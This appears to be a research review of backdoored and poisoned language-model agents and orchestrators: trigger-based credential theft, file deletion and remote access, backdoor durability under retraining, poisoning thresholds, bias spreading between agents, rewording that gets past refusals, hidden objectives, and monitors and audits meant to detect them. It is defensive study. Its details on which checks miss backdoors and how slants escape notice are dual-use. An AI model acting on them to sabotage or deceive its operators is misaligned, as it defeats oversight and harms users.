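The larger model's scores hardly changed. The smaller one lost about 6 points, which a careful operator might notice, but the clean fine-tune lost 7. The choice of clean reference therefore matters a lot, because the backdoored model looks damaged compared with the original but slightly better than the clean fine-tune. On the intended task of choosing the right command, the backdoored models scored 88% to 90% and the originals 57% to 60%, so an acceptance test would have favoured the backdoored models.

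Four benchmarks for safety and factual accuracy didn't reliably distinguish the backdoored models from clean ones either. On a test of truthfulness, the backdoored 8B model and the clean fine-tune scored within 0.3 points of each other. On a test that includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, the backdoored models did better. The only sizeable gap was on a test of social bias, where the clean 8B fine-tune scored 92.3 and the backdoored one 84.6. But this gap appeared at only one model size, and Pallakonda and colleagues couldn't rule out chance because they had only one clean fine-tune to compare.

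### Three checks that caught it

Pallakonda and colleagues also tried to detect their own backdoor, and three methods worked.

The simplest defense is a monitor that inspects each command before the harness runs it. A small classifier sorts commands into safe, warning and critical. A language model then reads the conversation around each critical command and judges whether the user's request warrants it. On 10,007 commands, the recommended version caught every malicious one and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones, with an average delay of about half a second. The classifier alone also caught every malicious command, but it wrongly flagged 16.35% of the legitimate ones, too many for practical use. With a smaller language model as the judge, the monitor cleared two malicious commands, which made it worse than the classifier alone.

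The 100% detection rate covers only one malicious command, repeated in different conversations, and that command looks dangerous even without context. A brief asking for a three-year cost comparison doesn't look dangerous, so the classifier would probably let it through. Even if a judge did read the brief, it would probably find that a request to compare suppliers warranted it.

The second method requires the model's weights and a way to run them. A tester gives the model ordinary prompts at a high temperature, a setting that makes its choice of words more random. At the highest temperature, the backdoored models issued the malicious command on about 2% to 4% of prompts that didn't contain the trigger, while the clean fine-tunes never did in 12,000 trials. At a rate of 2%, about 150 prompts would very likely produce the command at least once, far fewer than a tester would need to hit a rare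 trigger by chance.

But Pallakonda and colleagues recognised the command because they already knew its text. They suggest that the monitor's classifier could recognise an unknown command, though they haven't tested it on others. High temperatures would probably also make all of an orchestrator's briefs more erratic, so a tester would have to find the slanted ones among many that were merely odd.

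In the third method, an auditor measures how far the suspect model's weights have moved from the original model's. Any fine-tuning moves them, so the auditor also trains a clean model by the same procedure for comparison. By the measure Pallakonda and colleagues used, the backdoored 4B model had moved 2.2 times as far as its clean counterpart, and the backdoored 8B model about 1.5 times as far. The difference remained when they compared checkpoints after equal amounts of training.

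This audit might suit a modified orchestrator better than the other two methods because the auditor needn't recognise the harmful behaviour. However, it requires an honest account of how the publisher trained the model, and nobody knows how much error in that account the audit can tolerate. A slight bias towards one supplier might also change the weights less than a hidden upload does. Even a clear result would show only that the suspect model differs from the clean fine-tune, and someone would still have to find out what the difference does.

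### The cost in ordinary performance

In *Kerkoporta*, Syros and colleagues tried a harder target, coding agents that reason in writing and work through long tasks. They tested three malicious behaviours on Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters: deleting the user's working files, leaking the commands the user types, and giving the attacker remote access. On five well-known software projects absent from the training data, the stronger versions of the backdoor succeeded in 84% to 95% of triggered cases.

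Planting the backdoor made both models worse at ordinary work. Syros and colleagues then gave them a short round of reinforcement learning on harmless tasks to restore their performance. The table covers the version that leaks the user's commands.

| Checkpoint | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B original | 31.0 | 42.9 | – |
| 4B backdoored | 24.1 | 38.1 | 94.8% |
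| 4B after 12 steps of reinforcement learning | 35.6 | 40.9 | 96.2% |
| 9B original | 40.9 | 54.3 | – |
| 9B backdoored | 35.8 | 47.4 | 84.1% |
| 9B after 22 steps of reinforcement learning | 36.5 | 47.3 | 83.8% |

The 4B model recovered well and finished above the original on one of the two benchmarks. Syros and colleagues say that reinforcement learning recovers most or all of the loss, but for the 9B model this is true only if runs that exceeded the time limit are excluded. Without those runs, it scored 57.8 on TerminalBench-Lite, against 51.3 for the original, and 57.9 on SWE-bench Verified, against 59.2. It hardly recovered at all when they were included. An operator whose jobs have deadlines would count those runs as failures, and so could have had reason to question this model from ordinary monitoring of speed and task success.

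The loss wouldn't have shown that the model had a backdoor. Syros and colleagues compared their models with the originals rather than with clean fine-tunes, and they cite earlier work in which fine-tuning small coding models on clean data lowered scores by about five points. Some or all of the loss may therefore be an ordinary side effect of fine-tuning, as it was for the smaller SilentCall model. An operator who had just commissioned a fine-tune might well accept that explanation.

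When Syros and colleagues trained the models without any mention of the trigger in their reasoning, attack success on the unfamiliar projects fell to 1% for the 4B model and zero for the 9B model. Reading the successful models' reasoning would therefore have been a good way to notice the backdoor. But this check isn't dependable, because other researchers have trained models whose reasoning looks harmless while their outputs serve an attacker.

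### The same backdoor in another harness

Syros and colleagues trained the backdoor on recordings from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, and then ran the same checkpoints in two other harnesses. In Claude Code, attack success averaged 97% for the 4B model and 91% for the 9B model. In Pi, an open-source harness with a similar command tool, it was 74% and 77%. In OpenAI's Codex, where the model has to write commands in a different form, it fell to 37% and 63%. The models copied the malicious command almost perfectly whenever they issued it, so changing the harness mainly affected whether they issued it.

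A weaker effect in an unfamiliar harness reduces the risk to users of that harness, but it also makes tests run there more likely to miss the attack. Syros and colleagues also built versions that required a particular tool in the harness as well as the original trigger. With that tool present, the attack succeeded in 63% of triggered cases for the 4B model and 95% for the 9B model. It never succeeded with the tool removed, or in Pi. The experiment confirms that a trigger can depend on the harness, as Matsuoka's formula allows.

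Nobody has run the equivalent test on an orchestrator's briefs. Briefs are written in ordinary language rather than a fixed command format, so a slant in them might survive a change of harness more easily. The slant might also depend on which sub-agents are available, just as this backdoor depended on a tool.

### What later training does to a backdoor

A company that downloads a model often trains it further on its own tasks. Zhan and colleagues tested whether this training removes a backdoor already in the model. They planted a backdoor in three coding models that makes the agent send a file of credentials to an attacker when it reads text containing a trigger. Then, as an unsuspecting developer might, they fine-tuned each model on examples of good work and afterward used reinforcement learning to reward it for solving software problems.

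In the 7-billion-parameter model, attack success fell from 100% to 20% after the fine-tuning and was still 20% after the reinforcement learning. It ended at 7% in the 3-billion model and 8% in the 30-billion model.

The developer's examples don't contain the trigger, so fine-tuning doesn't directly teach the model to ignore it. The backdoor fades as a side effect, because the same weights support both the backdoor and the ordinary work. Zhan and colleagues describe one small training step with this approximation:

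$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta') \approx L_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\, G_{\text{bd}}^{\top} G_{\text{cl}}$$

Here L_bd is the backdoor loss, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the malicious command. The weights before and after the step are θ and θ′, and η is the step size. G_bd is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the backdoor loss fastest, and G_cl is the corresponding direction for the loss on ordinary work. Fine-tuning moves the weights against G_cl. A step that improves ordinary work therefore also strengthens the backdoor if the two directions partly agree, which makes their product positive, and weakens it if they partly oppose each other, which makes the product negative.

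In the 7B model, the directions were opposed at the start, so the formula predicts that the backdoor will erode. It also suggests that a backdoor would last if the starting loss were very low or the directions agreed. Zhan and colleagues varied each property while holding the other roughly constant, and found that both were associated with better survival. When they prepared a 7B model with both properties before release, attack success was 74% after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. At the end, this model and the less durable one each solved 9% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, so that benchmark did not reveal the difference in durability.

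The formula describes a single small step of fine-tuning and doesn't explain why reinforcement learning left the backdoor intact. Zhan and colleagues say the mechanism is unresolved. One plausible reason is that fine-tuning makes a model imitate someone else's work, which can overwrite much of what it knew, while reinforcement learning adjusts what the model already does. Syros and colleagues use this difference to explain why reinforcement learning restores ordinary skills, and it might also explain why the backdoor survived. If the trigger never comes up during training, training also never penalizes the malicious command. Fine-tuning also ran for 3,000 updates, while reinforcement learning ran for only 150 steps.

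Zhan and colleagues also saw attack success rise during reinforcement learning, from 6% to 12% in one test of the 30B model. The test had only 100 triggered cases, so the rise could easily be chance. There is better evidence that reinforcement learning didn't remove the triggered behavior left after fine-tuning.

This matters for orchestrators because some developers train theirs by reinforcement learning from an open model, as Su and colleagues did with Qwen3-8B. Nothing suggests that Qwen3-8B contains a backdoor, but if a starting model did, there would be little reason to expect training that rewards correct and cheap answers to remove it.

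Fine-tuning doesn't always erode a backdoor, either. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) put poisoned documents into the pretraining text of models they built from scratch, then turned the models into command-line agents with entirely clean training. The backdoor hardly worked before the clean training, because the models hadn't yet learned the conversation format. With the more effective of two trigger types, attacks on the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded 92.0% of the time after fine-tuning and 92.7% after the two remaining stages, which included reinforcement learning. The clean training had given the model the skills to act on what it had learned from the poisoned text.

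These percentages aren't comparable with those of Zhan and colleagues, who gave the model one attempt at each task. Hu and colleagues gave it 32 attempts and counted a success if any of them produced the malicious command. A 92.7% success rate is therefore compatible with a chance of about 8% per attempt. An agent that often encounters the trigger would still be dangerous, but someone who tested the trigger once might not see the malicious command. The less effective type of trigger reached only 10.5%, even with 32 attempts.

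Success rose with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, the largest model kept less of its backdoor than the 7B model did, so the *Sleeper Agents* finding that larger models retain backdoors better doesn't seem to hold generally.

### How many poisoned examples it takes

Some attackers can only add material to someone else's training data. Researchers used to express the amount they need as a percentage of that data, which made large models look safer because they train on more text. Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, found that the number of documents matters more. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, but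 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

The payload was very narrow, since the trigger only made the model produce gibberish. Anthropic itself describes these as simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They repeated the experiment during fine-tuning with a more serious behaviour, compliance with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

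Pallakonda and colleagues found the same pattern for their hidden upload, but with a higher threshold. In 161 training runs on the 4B model, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up nearly half of the data. It usually took hold with about 1,000 or more. Near the threshold, the outcome depended heavily on chance. Four runs that differed only in their random starting point had almost identical training losses, but their attack success ranged from 23% to 99.7%, so a developer could not have told from the training loss alone which of them had a working backdoor.

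Adding more poisoned examples also made some backdoors easier to find. When the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, most of the successful runs produced models that also sent credentials on more than 2% of ordinary requests, so an operator could detect them without knowing the trigger.

Nobody has measured how many examples it takes to slant an orchestrator's briefs, and the thresholds for other behaviours vary too much to give a reliable estimate. Still, a company that trains its purchasing orchestrator on tens of thousands of old orders can't assume that the clean majority will cancel the effect of a few hundred slanted ones.

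### Correct answers by a different route

In most of these experiments, the agent does something plainly harmful. *Watch Out for Your Agents!* (Yang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes a subtler design, called a thought-attack, that changes the agent's intermediate steps but leaves its final answer correct. This is the closest single-model counterpart to a distorted brief.

Researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to use software tools. Three of the tools could translate text, and a backdoor made the agent prefer one of them. On 100 translation requests, the backdoored agents called the favoured tool much more often than the clean agent did, yet they completed about as many tasks. A user who looked only at the translations would have had no reason to complain. But even one call to the favoured tool would show the user's text to its owner.

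The trigger is a request for a translation, so within translation work the backdoor behaves much like a standing bias. It resembles an orchestrator that always gives a certain kind of job to the same sub-agent. Unlike a slanted brief, this preference is easy to see by counting the calls to each tool.

Yang and colleagues also trained a shopping agent in a way that closely resembles the Birch example. After training on 50 poisoned examples, the agent searched only for one brand of sneakers in all 100 test requests. It completed 94% of the purchases, compared with 86% for the clean agent, so a check on task success would have favoured it. But the benchmark's reward score, which depends on how well the product fits the request, fell from 65 to 48, a drop in quality that the completion rate did not reflect.

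That worked because the favoured brand often didn't have the best shoe. With two equally good suppliers, like Alder and Birch, the quality score wouldn't fall.

An agent's early steps don't always determine the later ones. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) inserted triggers at different stages of an agent's work and recorded whether they persisted. With a GPT model, 44% of the triggers inserted at the planning stage persisted, compared with 60% for tool use and 78% for memory. Most of these attacks insert text into the agent's workflow without changing the model's weights, so they are only loosely comparable with a modified orchestrator. Still, the results suggest that an auditor shouldn't assume a slanted plan always leads to a slanted result.

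### Payloads that are easy to recognise

Researchers need to know whether an attack has worked, so they usually choose behaviours that they can recognise automatically.

| Experiment | Hidden behaviour | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | Text becomes far less predictable |
| Hu and colleagues | Downloading and running a script | Attacker's address in the command |
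| Pallakonda and colleagues | Uploading credentials | A fixed piece of text in the command |
| Syros and colleagues | Deleting files, leaking commands or opening remote access | Command runs and has the intended effect |
| Zhan and colleagues | Uploading a file of credentials | The exact command appears |
| Yang and colleagues | Preferring one translation tool | Tool's name in the log |

A slanted brief has no such sign. The orchestrator might use a three-year comparison in one task and an older audit in the next, and each choice is defensible by itself. To measure how well the attack works, a researcher would have to compare many of its briefs with those a clean reference model writes for the same tasks.

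The high success rates may not carry over to this case. Pallakonda and colleagues used a single fixed command partly because small models learn it more easily. A slant that takes a different form in each task might be harder to train into a model, although the shopping agent learned its brand preference from a few dozen examples. Such a slant would also be harder to catch with a monitor that looks for dangerous commands.

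In the experiments with modified agents, the agent does the damage through its own actions. A modified orchestrator would have to work through unmodified sub-agents, which might ignore a slight change in their instructions, correct for it or amplify it. None of these studies measured how a second model responds.

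## Experiments in which one agent sways the others

In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing whether a clean sub-agent follows a slanted brief. They built small teams of agents to predict which secondary-school students would fail their final exam. An explaining agent read statistics about past students and summarized what tends to predict failure. A predicting agent then read the summary and estimated each new student's chance of failing.

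Wu and colleagues covertly instructed the explaining agent to favour one sex in borderline cases without losing accuracy or revealing the preference. The predicting agent had no such instruction, so any shift in its predictions had to come through the summary, much as a modified orchestrator's influence has to come through its briefs.

### How far a hidden preference travels

The researchers measured the shift with a quantity they call Favor Bias Strength, or FBS:

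$$\text{FBS}=(b_f-r_f)+(r_{\bar f}-b_{\bar f})$$

Here b is the share of a group that the team predicts will fail when no agent has the covert instruction, and r is the share it predicts will fail when an agent does. The subscript f marks the favoured group and f̄ the other. If a team predicts that 30% of each group will fail without the covert instruction, but 20% of the favoured group and 35% of the other with it, FBS is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15.

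Rearranging the terms shows what the number means:

$$\text{FBS}=(r_{\bar f}-r_f)-(b_{\bar f}-b_f)$$

FBS is the gap between the groups when the covert instruction is present, minus the gap when it is absent, so any difference between the sexes that a clean team already predicts cancels out. Calculating FBS requires a clean reference, as would measuring a preference for Birch.

The table shows FBS when only the explaining agent had the covert instruction. Both agents in each team used the same model. The two datasets cover courses in mathematics and Portuguese.

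| Model | Maths, favouring female students | Maths, favouring male students | Portuguese, favouring female students | Portuguese, favouring male students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 | +0.228 | +0.069 | +0.018 | +0.103 |
| Qwen3.6+ | +0.145 | −0.034 | −0.003 | +0.086 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.066 | +0.008 | −0.006 | +0.001 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +0.006 | +0.050 | −0.067 | +0.031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.031 | +0.040 | +0.005 | −0.028 |

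A clean agent can follow a slanted summary, but often doesn't. Only five of the 20 results are more than twice their standard deviation, and three of the five are only just above that threshold. All five are for Gemini-3 or Qwen3.6+. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 20, but the Gemini-3 result of +0.228 is too large to explain by chance.

The results near zero are only weak evidence that Claude or DeepSeek would resist a three-point lean like the one towards Birch. The maths test set had only about 79 students, and the standard deviations in the table run from 0.026 to 0.076, so an experiment of this size would usually miss a lean that small.

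A preference also weakened when it was passed on through the summary. On the maths data, FBS averaged 0.083 over the five models when the explaining agent had the covert instruction to favour female students, and 0.205 when the predicting agent had it. An orchestrator that can only write to its sub-agents probably has less influence than someone who can modify the sub-agents directly.

Wu and colleagues think a bias has the most effect when it agrees with the data. When a single agent made the predictions, favouring female students had more effect in maths and favouring male students had more effect in Portuguese. They report that the favoured sex also had the higher pass rate in each case. Two datasets are not much to generalise from, but if the pattern holds elsewhere, a bias towards Birch would spread most easily on contracts where Birch already looks slightly better, which are also where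 a reviewer would be least likely to question it.

The effects were larger when several agents shared the preference. With both agents biased, Gemini-3 reached +0.497 on the maths data. In a larger team with a judging agent, Gemini-3's FBS was +0.366 when all three agents were biased, almost double the sum of their separate effects. The joint effect also exceeded the sum for GPT-5.4 but fell short of it for the other three models, so the results don't support Wu and colleagues' description of this as a general pattern.

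Still, the joint case matters for orchestrators because one orchestrator writes to every sub-agent and could slant the cost comparison and the risk review in the same direction.

The larger team also had a conventional statistical predictor, trained on past students' records. The judging agent decided only when this predictor and the language model disagreed. With this arrangement, the average effect of a biased predicting agent fell by 74%, but that of a biased explaining agent fell much less, from 0.083 to 0.057, perhaps because the judging agent read the slanted summary too.

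Wu and colleagues created the bias with a prompt and changed no weights. Their explaining agent also didn't split a task, choose sub-agents or reject results, so it had only part of an orchestrator's influence.

### Wording that looks irrelevant

The slanted summaries could discuss sex and exam results, so an attentive reader might notice the slant. But a brief might also steer a sub-agent through wording with no visible connection to the decision.

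In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) gave models a short story followed by an unrelated moral question. They rewrote each of the story's six sentences without changing its meaning. The open model Qwen3-8B answered "no" with 94% probability after the original story, but "yes" with 99.93% probability after a carefully chosen set of rewordings.

This is possible because small effects add up. Boix-Adsera and Tessler work with log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of one answer's probability to the other's. On this scale, each choice of wording adds or subtracts a roughly fixed amount. The total change in the story example is about 10 units. Rewording all six sentences makes a "yes" nearly certain, but if they contributed equally, rewording just one would raise the chance of a "yes" from 6% to only about 25%.

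The simple sum typically explained about three-quarters of the variation between prompts. Rewordings chosen for one model also tended to push other models in the same direction. An orchestrator from one company might therefore be able to sway another company's sub-agents through briefs in which a human reader would find nothing wrong.

But this result falls well short of showing that a modified orchestrator could sway its sub-agents in the same way. Boix-Adsera and Tessler found the effective wordings by testing thousands of prompts, and nobody has shown that fine-tuning could teach an orchestrator to write such wordings for new tasks. They also asked questions with no evidence to weigh, such as whether the model prefers 5 or 7. A sub-agent comparing two price lists has figures to go on and would probably be harder to sway.

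### Sub-agents rarely stop what a planner lets through

A sub-agent might be better at resisting a brief that is plainly harmful, since developers train models to refuse such requests. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, using a planner that writes steps and an executor that carries them out. The planner was an unmodified model, and the harm came from the user's request.

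The researchers wrote 30 harmful requests, on topics such as data theft, fraud and sabotage. Each request had a blunt version and a version reworded as routine office work. They measured how often the executor complied in five conditions.

| What the executor received | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt request | 43.3% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 35.6% |
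| Reworded request | 64.4% | 25.6% | 23.3% | 50.0% |
| Planner's response to the reworded request, as an ordinary message | 41.1% | 25.6% | 27.8% | 41.1% |
| Planner's response to the blunt request, presented as approved | 31.1% | 1.1% | 37.8% | 43.3% |
| Planner's response to the reworded request, presented as approved | 43.3% | 8.9% | 38.9% | 56.7% |

Liu and colleagues calculate three differences from these rates. The effect of rewording is the second row minus the first, the effect of the planner is the third minus the second, and the effect of approval is the fifth minus the third. Their sum is the fifth row minus the first. For GPT-4o-mini, the effects are +21, −23 and +2 percentage points, which sum to zero. An operator who compared only the direct request with the full team would conclude that the team made no difference, even though rewording and the planner had large, opposite effects.

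The planner's protective effect came from refusing. GPT-4o-mini, the executor, complied in 6.3% of cases when the Claude planner refused a blunt request and in 78.6% when the planner wrote steps. These percentages match 1 case in 16 and 11 in 14, so they are rough. The planner also probably refused the most obviously harmful requests, which left the executor with those it was more likely to carry out anyway. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that turning a request into steps makes it more dangerous, but it suggests that this executor seldom stopped what the planner had let through. A modified orchestrator would have no reason to refuse its own slanted plan.

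As executor, Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with 38.9% of the reworded requests when Claude Haiku was the planner and 75.6% when the planner was a second copy of Gemini. Nobody had tampered with either planner, but the result shows how much a sub-agent's behaviour can depend on the model that instructs it.

Telling the executor that the planner had approved the task raised compliance by 11 points for Gemini and 16 for DeepSeek, hardly changed it for GPT-4o-mini and lowered it by 17 for Claude. Telling the executor to judge the task independently had a clearer effect. Compliance fell from 60.0% with the approval wording to 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 23.3% for DeepSeek.

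That is encouraging for requests a model can recognise as harmful, but an independent sub-agent has no reason to object to a three-year cost comparison. In some systems the orchestrator also writes the sub-agent's standing instructions, and a modified orchestrator could leave this instruction out.

The exact percentages are uncertain. All four executors were small models with no tools, so they could only write about the harmful task. None of the twelve differences in the main experiment remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When Liu and colleagues added 84 requests adapted from other benchmarks, rewording had a clear effect, of 16 to 24 points, on every model except Claude.

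GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer counted as compliance, and two other models rejudged 898 of the answers. Agreement between pairs of judges was only 0.36 to 0.56, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o-mini found compliance in 47.7% of the GPT executor's answers, while the other two judges found it in 19.5% and 25.5%.

### A hidden coordinator and a perfect score

*Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) reports, from 365 runs with teams of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents, that an orchestrator can change how its sub-agents work while their output stays perfect. Ordinary checks would miss such a change.

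Some teams had a visible leader, some had no leader, and the rest had a hidden coordinator that edited and redistributed messages. The other agents saw these messages as automatic policy updates. Nobody changed any model's weights or gave the coordinator a harmful goal.

In 125 of the runs, the teams reviewed a software specification with three planted errors. They found each error in at least 98% of runs, whether or not they had a hidden coordinator. In another task, the teams discussed an ethical dilemma under pressure from an automated system. Here the teams with a hidden coordinator scored higher on what Fukui calls the Dissociation Index:

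$$\text{DI}=z(\text{private})+z(\text{protective})-z(\text{sexual})$$

The first term is the share of an agent team's actions that are private notes instead of messages. The other terms are counts of protective and sexual words. The z means that each term is measured in standard deviations from the average run. When all agents also had long ethical instructions, teams with a hidden coordinator scored about one standard deviation higher than teams with a visible leader. Fukui concludes that tests of output cannot detect this internal distortion.

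The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The index shifted in the ethical discussion, while the perfect scores came from the software review, so no run showed both a distorted process and a perfect result. The review may also have been too easy for the model, and because every team passed, it couldn't reveal differences between them. The keyword scoring was also generous. It registered hits in all 60 runs where the specification had no planted errors, although far fewer for the two technical errors.

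It is also unclear whether the index measures a problem. The hidden coordinator knew that the others couldn't see its statements directly, so it had good reason to write more private notes. These notes made up 43.7% of its actions, which raised the team's score because the index covers all the agents. This one agent accounted for about half of the difference in private notes between teams with hidden and visible leaders.

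The other agents better show what happens to clean sub-agents. Private notes made up 11.2% of their actions under a hidden coordinator and 6.1% in teams without a leader. The difference may be real, but Fukui found it in an exploratory analysis, and more private notes don't necessarily mean worse judgement. Fukui also cautions that these are keyword measures, not clinical constructs.

### A malicious model among its peers

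In *Among Us*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) did change the weights in some experiments. They took five copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, each fine-tuned for a different subject, and added a malicious sixth. They made it malicious in one of four ways: with a prompt, by altering its internal activity as it ran, by fine-tuning it on bad answers, or by reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers.

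The damage depended heavily on how the models worked together. In the worst case, average performance fell by 35% in a system where a router sends each question to one model. It fell by less than 5% in a debate, where the models read one another's answers and revise their own. A debate gives the honest models a chance to correct the malicious one, which a sub-agent that sees only its own brief doesn't have.

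In routing systems, the model trained by reinforcement learning lowered performance by 12.3% on average, compared with 3.2% for the prompted one. Experiments that use prompts, like the one on exam predictions, might therefore underestimate how much damage a change to the weights can do. But the difference between the trained and prompted models was much less clear in debates, where models influence each other through text, as an orchestrator and its sub-agents do.

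When the model trained by reinforcement learning to prefer wrong answers joined the debates, the group's scores fell on four of the ten benchmarks and rose on six. On a set of school maths problems, the score rose from 65.3% to 72.6%. The group had five models without the new member and six with it, so an extra participant may have helped despite its training. An operator who ran only the maths benchmark would have concluded that the malicious model improved the group.

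Yang and colleagues built their malicious models to give wrong or unsafe answers, and the damage showed up in the benchmark results for most systems. But a modified orchestrator that prefers one acceptable supplier would leave the answers correct. The malicious model was also always one of several peers, and it never split the task or wrote instructions for the others.

### How much clean teams drift

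Teams go wrong without any tampering, and some of their ordinary errors look just like the distortions a modified orchestrator might cause.

In one case from Shen and colleagues' study of AI organizations, a regional bank asks for ways to make its consumer loans more profitable. Working alone, Claude Opus 4.1 declined to target the most profitable customers because it recognised this as predatory lending, and proposed a financial health programme instead. A team of agents using the same model proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them loans with automatic refinancing. On scales from 0 to 1, the team scored 0.8 for business value and 0.35 for ethics, while the single agent scored 0.1 and 1.0.

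Some agents in these teams raised ethical concerns, but others ignored their emails and then stopped including those agents. In one software project, an agent approved a colleague's plan that would recommend as much misinformation as possible, although it had written a more balanced version itself. Someone looking for sabotage could easily conclude that these transcripts show it.

Single agents refused more often than teams, but this explains only part of the difference between them. The difference shrank from 2.92 to 2.27 points on a seven-point scale when Shen and colleagues left out the refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also found the teams' proposals less ethical.

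How much a team drifts depends on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap almost disappeared in the consultancy tasks and a hospital task but stayed the same in a news recommendation task. The GPT models showed little or no gap. An operator who replaces an orchestrator therefore can't use the old team's error rate as the baseline for the new one.

Splitting a task can also remove the context that a sub-agent needs to recognise a problem. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tests computer-operating agents on tasks where the user's request is harmless but the environment contains a danger, such as a fake login page. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took a harmful action in at least one of three attempts on 73.0% of the 300 tasks when it worked alone, and on 92.7% when it carried out sub-tasks from a GPT-5 orchestrator.

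To find out why, Ding and colleagues took 43 tasks that Claude had refused alone but that the team had carried out. They gave Claude either the user's original request or the orchestrator's full list of sub-tasks. Claude took a harmful action on 27.9% of the tasks when given the original request and on 79.1% when given the list. Choosing only tasks on which the two arrangements had differed exaggerates the gap. But Claude was the same in both cases, so this is good evidence that a brief can change what a clean sub-agent does, even when nobody intends it to.

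The size of the sub-tasks also affected how often the orchestrator refused. In a sample of 80 tasks, it refused 5 when it handed out work in very small steps and 15 when it had to describe the whole job at once. The sub-agent refused only one or two in either case. A modified orchestrator could therefore make its sub-agents less careful by dividing the work more finely, and an operator might mistake this for thorough planning.

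Clean orchestrators also make poor use of warnings. Each task in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* plants one sub-agent with a risky goal in a team of four. When another sub-agent contradicted its advice, the orchestrators still acted on that advice in 72.0% of cases on average. These conflicts were uncommon, since contradicting evidence often never reached the orchestrator. Because of the planted sub-agent, the figure doesn't describe ordinary teams.

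The same experiments show that an orchestrator can reach a good outcome through a bad process. In one harness, the two Kimi models left the least damage at the end of their tasks, so an operator who judged only the final state would have ranked them first. But they followed the contradicted advice in 92% and 100% of cases, more than any other orchestrator.

### Telling tampering from ordinary error

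A single suspicious transcript is therefore poor evidence of tampering. Suppose, using invented figures, that a clean purchasing orchestrator doesn't ask about repair times in 30% of its runs, a modified one doesn't ask in 45%, and 1 orchestrator in 100 is modified. After seeing one run without the question, an auditor should raise the probability of tampering from 1% to only about 1.5%.

Repeated runs are far more informative. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, about 160 runs with each checkpoint would be enough to distinguish a 30% rate from a 45% rate, if the rest of the system stays the same.

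The auditor also has to run the whole team together. Testing the sub-agents alone is no better than testing the orchestrator in a chat window, because the sub-agents are unmodified and will behave well when given good instructions.

### The experiment that is still missing

No published experiment is known to combine an orchestrator with modified weights, clean sub-agents and a full set of operational checks. The work on exam predictions has a clean downstream agent, but the bias comes from a prompt rather than modified weights. *Among Us* uses an agent with modified weights, but that agent is a peer, not an orchestrator. The studies of single models with hidden triggers include many ordinary checks, but those models had no sub-agents to direct.

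Such an experiment would need at least three orchestrators: the original release, a harmless fine-tune and a slanted fine-tune made by the same procedure. Each orchestrator would direct the same unmodified sub-agents on the same tasks. Researchers would then run the usual benchmarks, acceptance tests and spot checks to see whether an operator would have approved the slanted version.

They would also need to find out where the distortion enters. One way is to save every brief and give it to fresh copies of the sub-agents outside the team. If the copies' reports favour Birch, the distortion comes from the briefs. If the reports are balanced but the final recommendation isn't, the orchestrator is distorting the work when it accepts, rejects or combines results. An operator could catch this second kind of distortion by comparing the reports with the recommendation, but that comparison wouldn't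 detect a slant in the reports themselves.

The answer will probably differ between sub-agents, as it did between Gemini-3 and Claude in the exam predictions, so testing one model wouldn't be enough. The tests needn't be expensive, since capable orchestrators can be small and detecting a ten-point preference would take only about 390 tasks per orchestrator.

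## Blind audits that question the model

An operator with a suspect orchestrator doesn't know what to look for, unlike researchers who planted a backdoor themselves. Auditing games test detection under conditions closer to the operator's. One team trains a model with a deliberately hidden flaw, called a model organism. A second team, which knows little or nothing about the flaw, examines the model and reports what it thinks is wrong. The researchers can score the report because the first team knows what the flaw is.

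Marks and colleagues (2025) ran an influential early auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their model had learned during training to exploit weaknesses in the automated scoring of its answers and to conceal this. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recall in *AuditBench* that three of the four auditing teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. Lamerton and Roger (2026) note in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that direct questioning never worked under realistic conditions. An operator who rents an orchestrator from a vendor has about as much access as the fourth team.

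Human auditors can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, therefore gave the same model to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. In one run, an agent suspected from the model's internal activity that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fix on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Searching the training data and reading internal activity were the key methods here too. Both rates may overstate the agents' general ability, since the researchers had also used this game to develop them.

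### Success rates by method

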